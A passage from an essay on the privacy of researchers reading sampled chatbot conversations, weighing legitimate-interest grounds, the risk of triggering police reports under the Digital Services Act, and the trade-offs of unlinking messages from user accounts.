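A sample of about a thousand conversations that isn't linked to accounts and is deleted on a fixed date intrudes little on most of the people in it. Legitimate interest might therefore cover its use for users who haven't opted out and for data that aren't sensitive.

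Reading conversations is more intrusive when the police may become involved. Someone who confides in a chatbot may fear a police visit more than a researcher reading her messages, and companies have been under pressure to report more since Tumbler Ridge. Research could end up identifying suspects for the police even if nobody intends it to. If a researcher reads a threat, the company may become "aware" of it in the sense of the Digital Services Act, and so have to report it.

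Cutting the link to accounts before anyone reads the text prevents most of this, because the researcher can't identify the writer, but it also means she can't help them. This is a real loss when someone threatens others, though abuse monitoring should already have checked for threats when the messages arrived. The loss is smaller for the woman in the example. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. She needed whatever help the chatbot could offer, such as the number of a crisis line, on the evening she wrote the message, six weeks before any researcher would have opened it.
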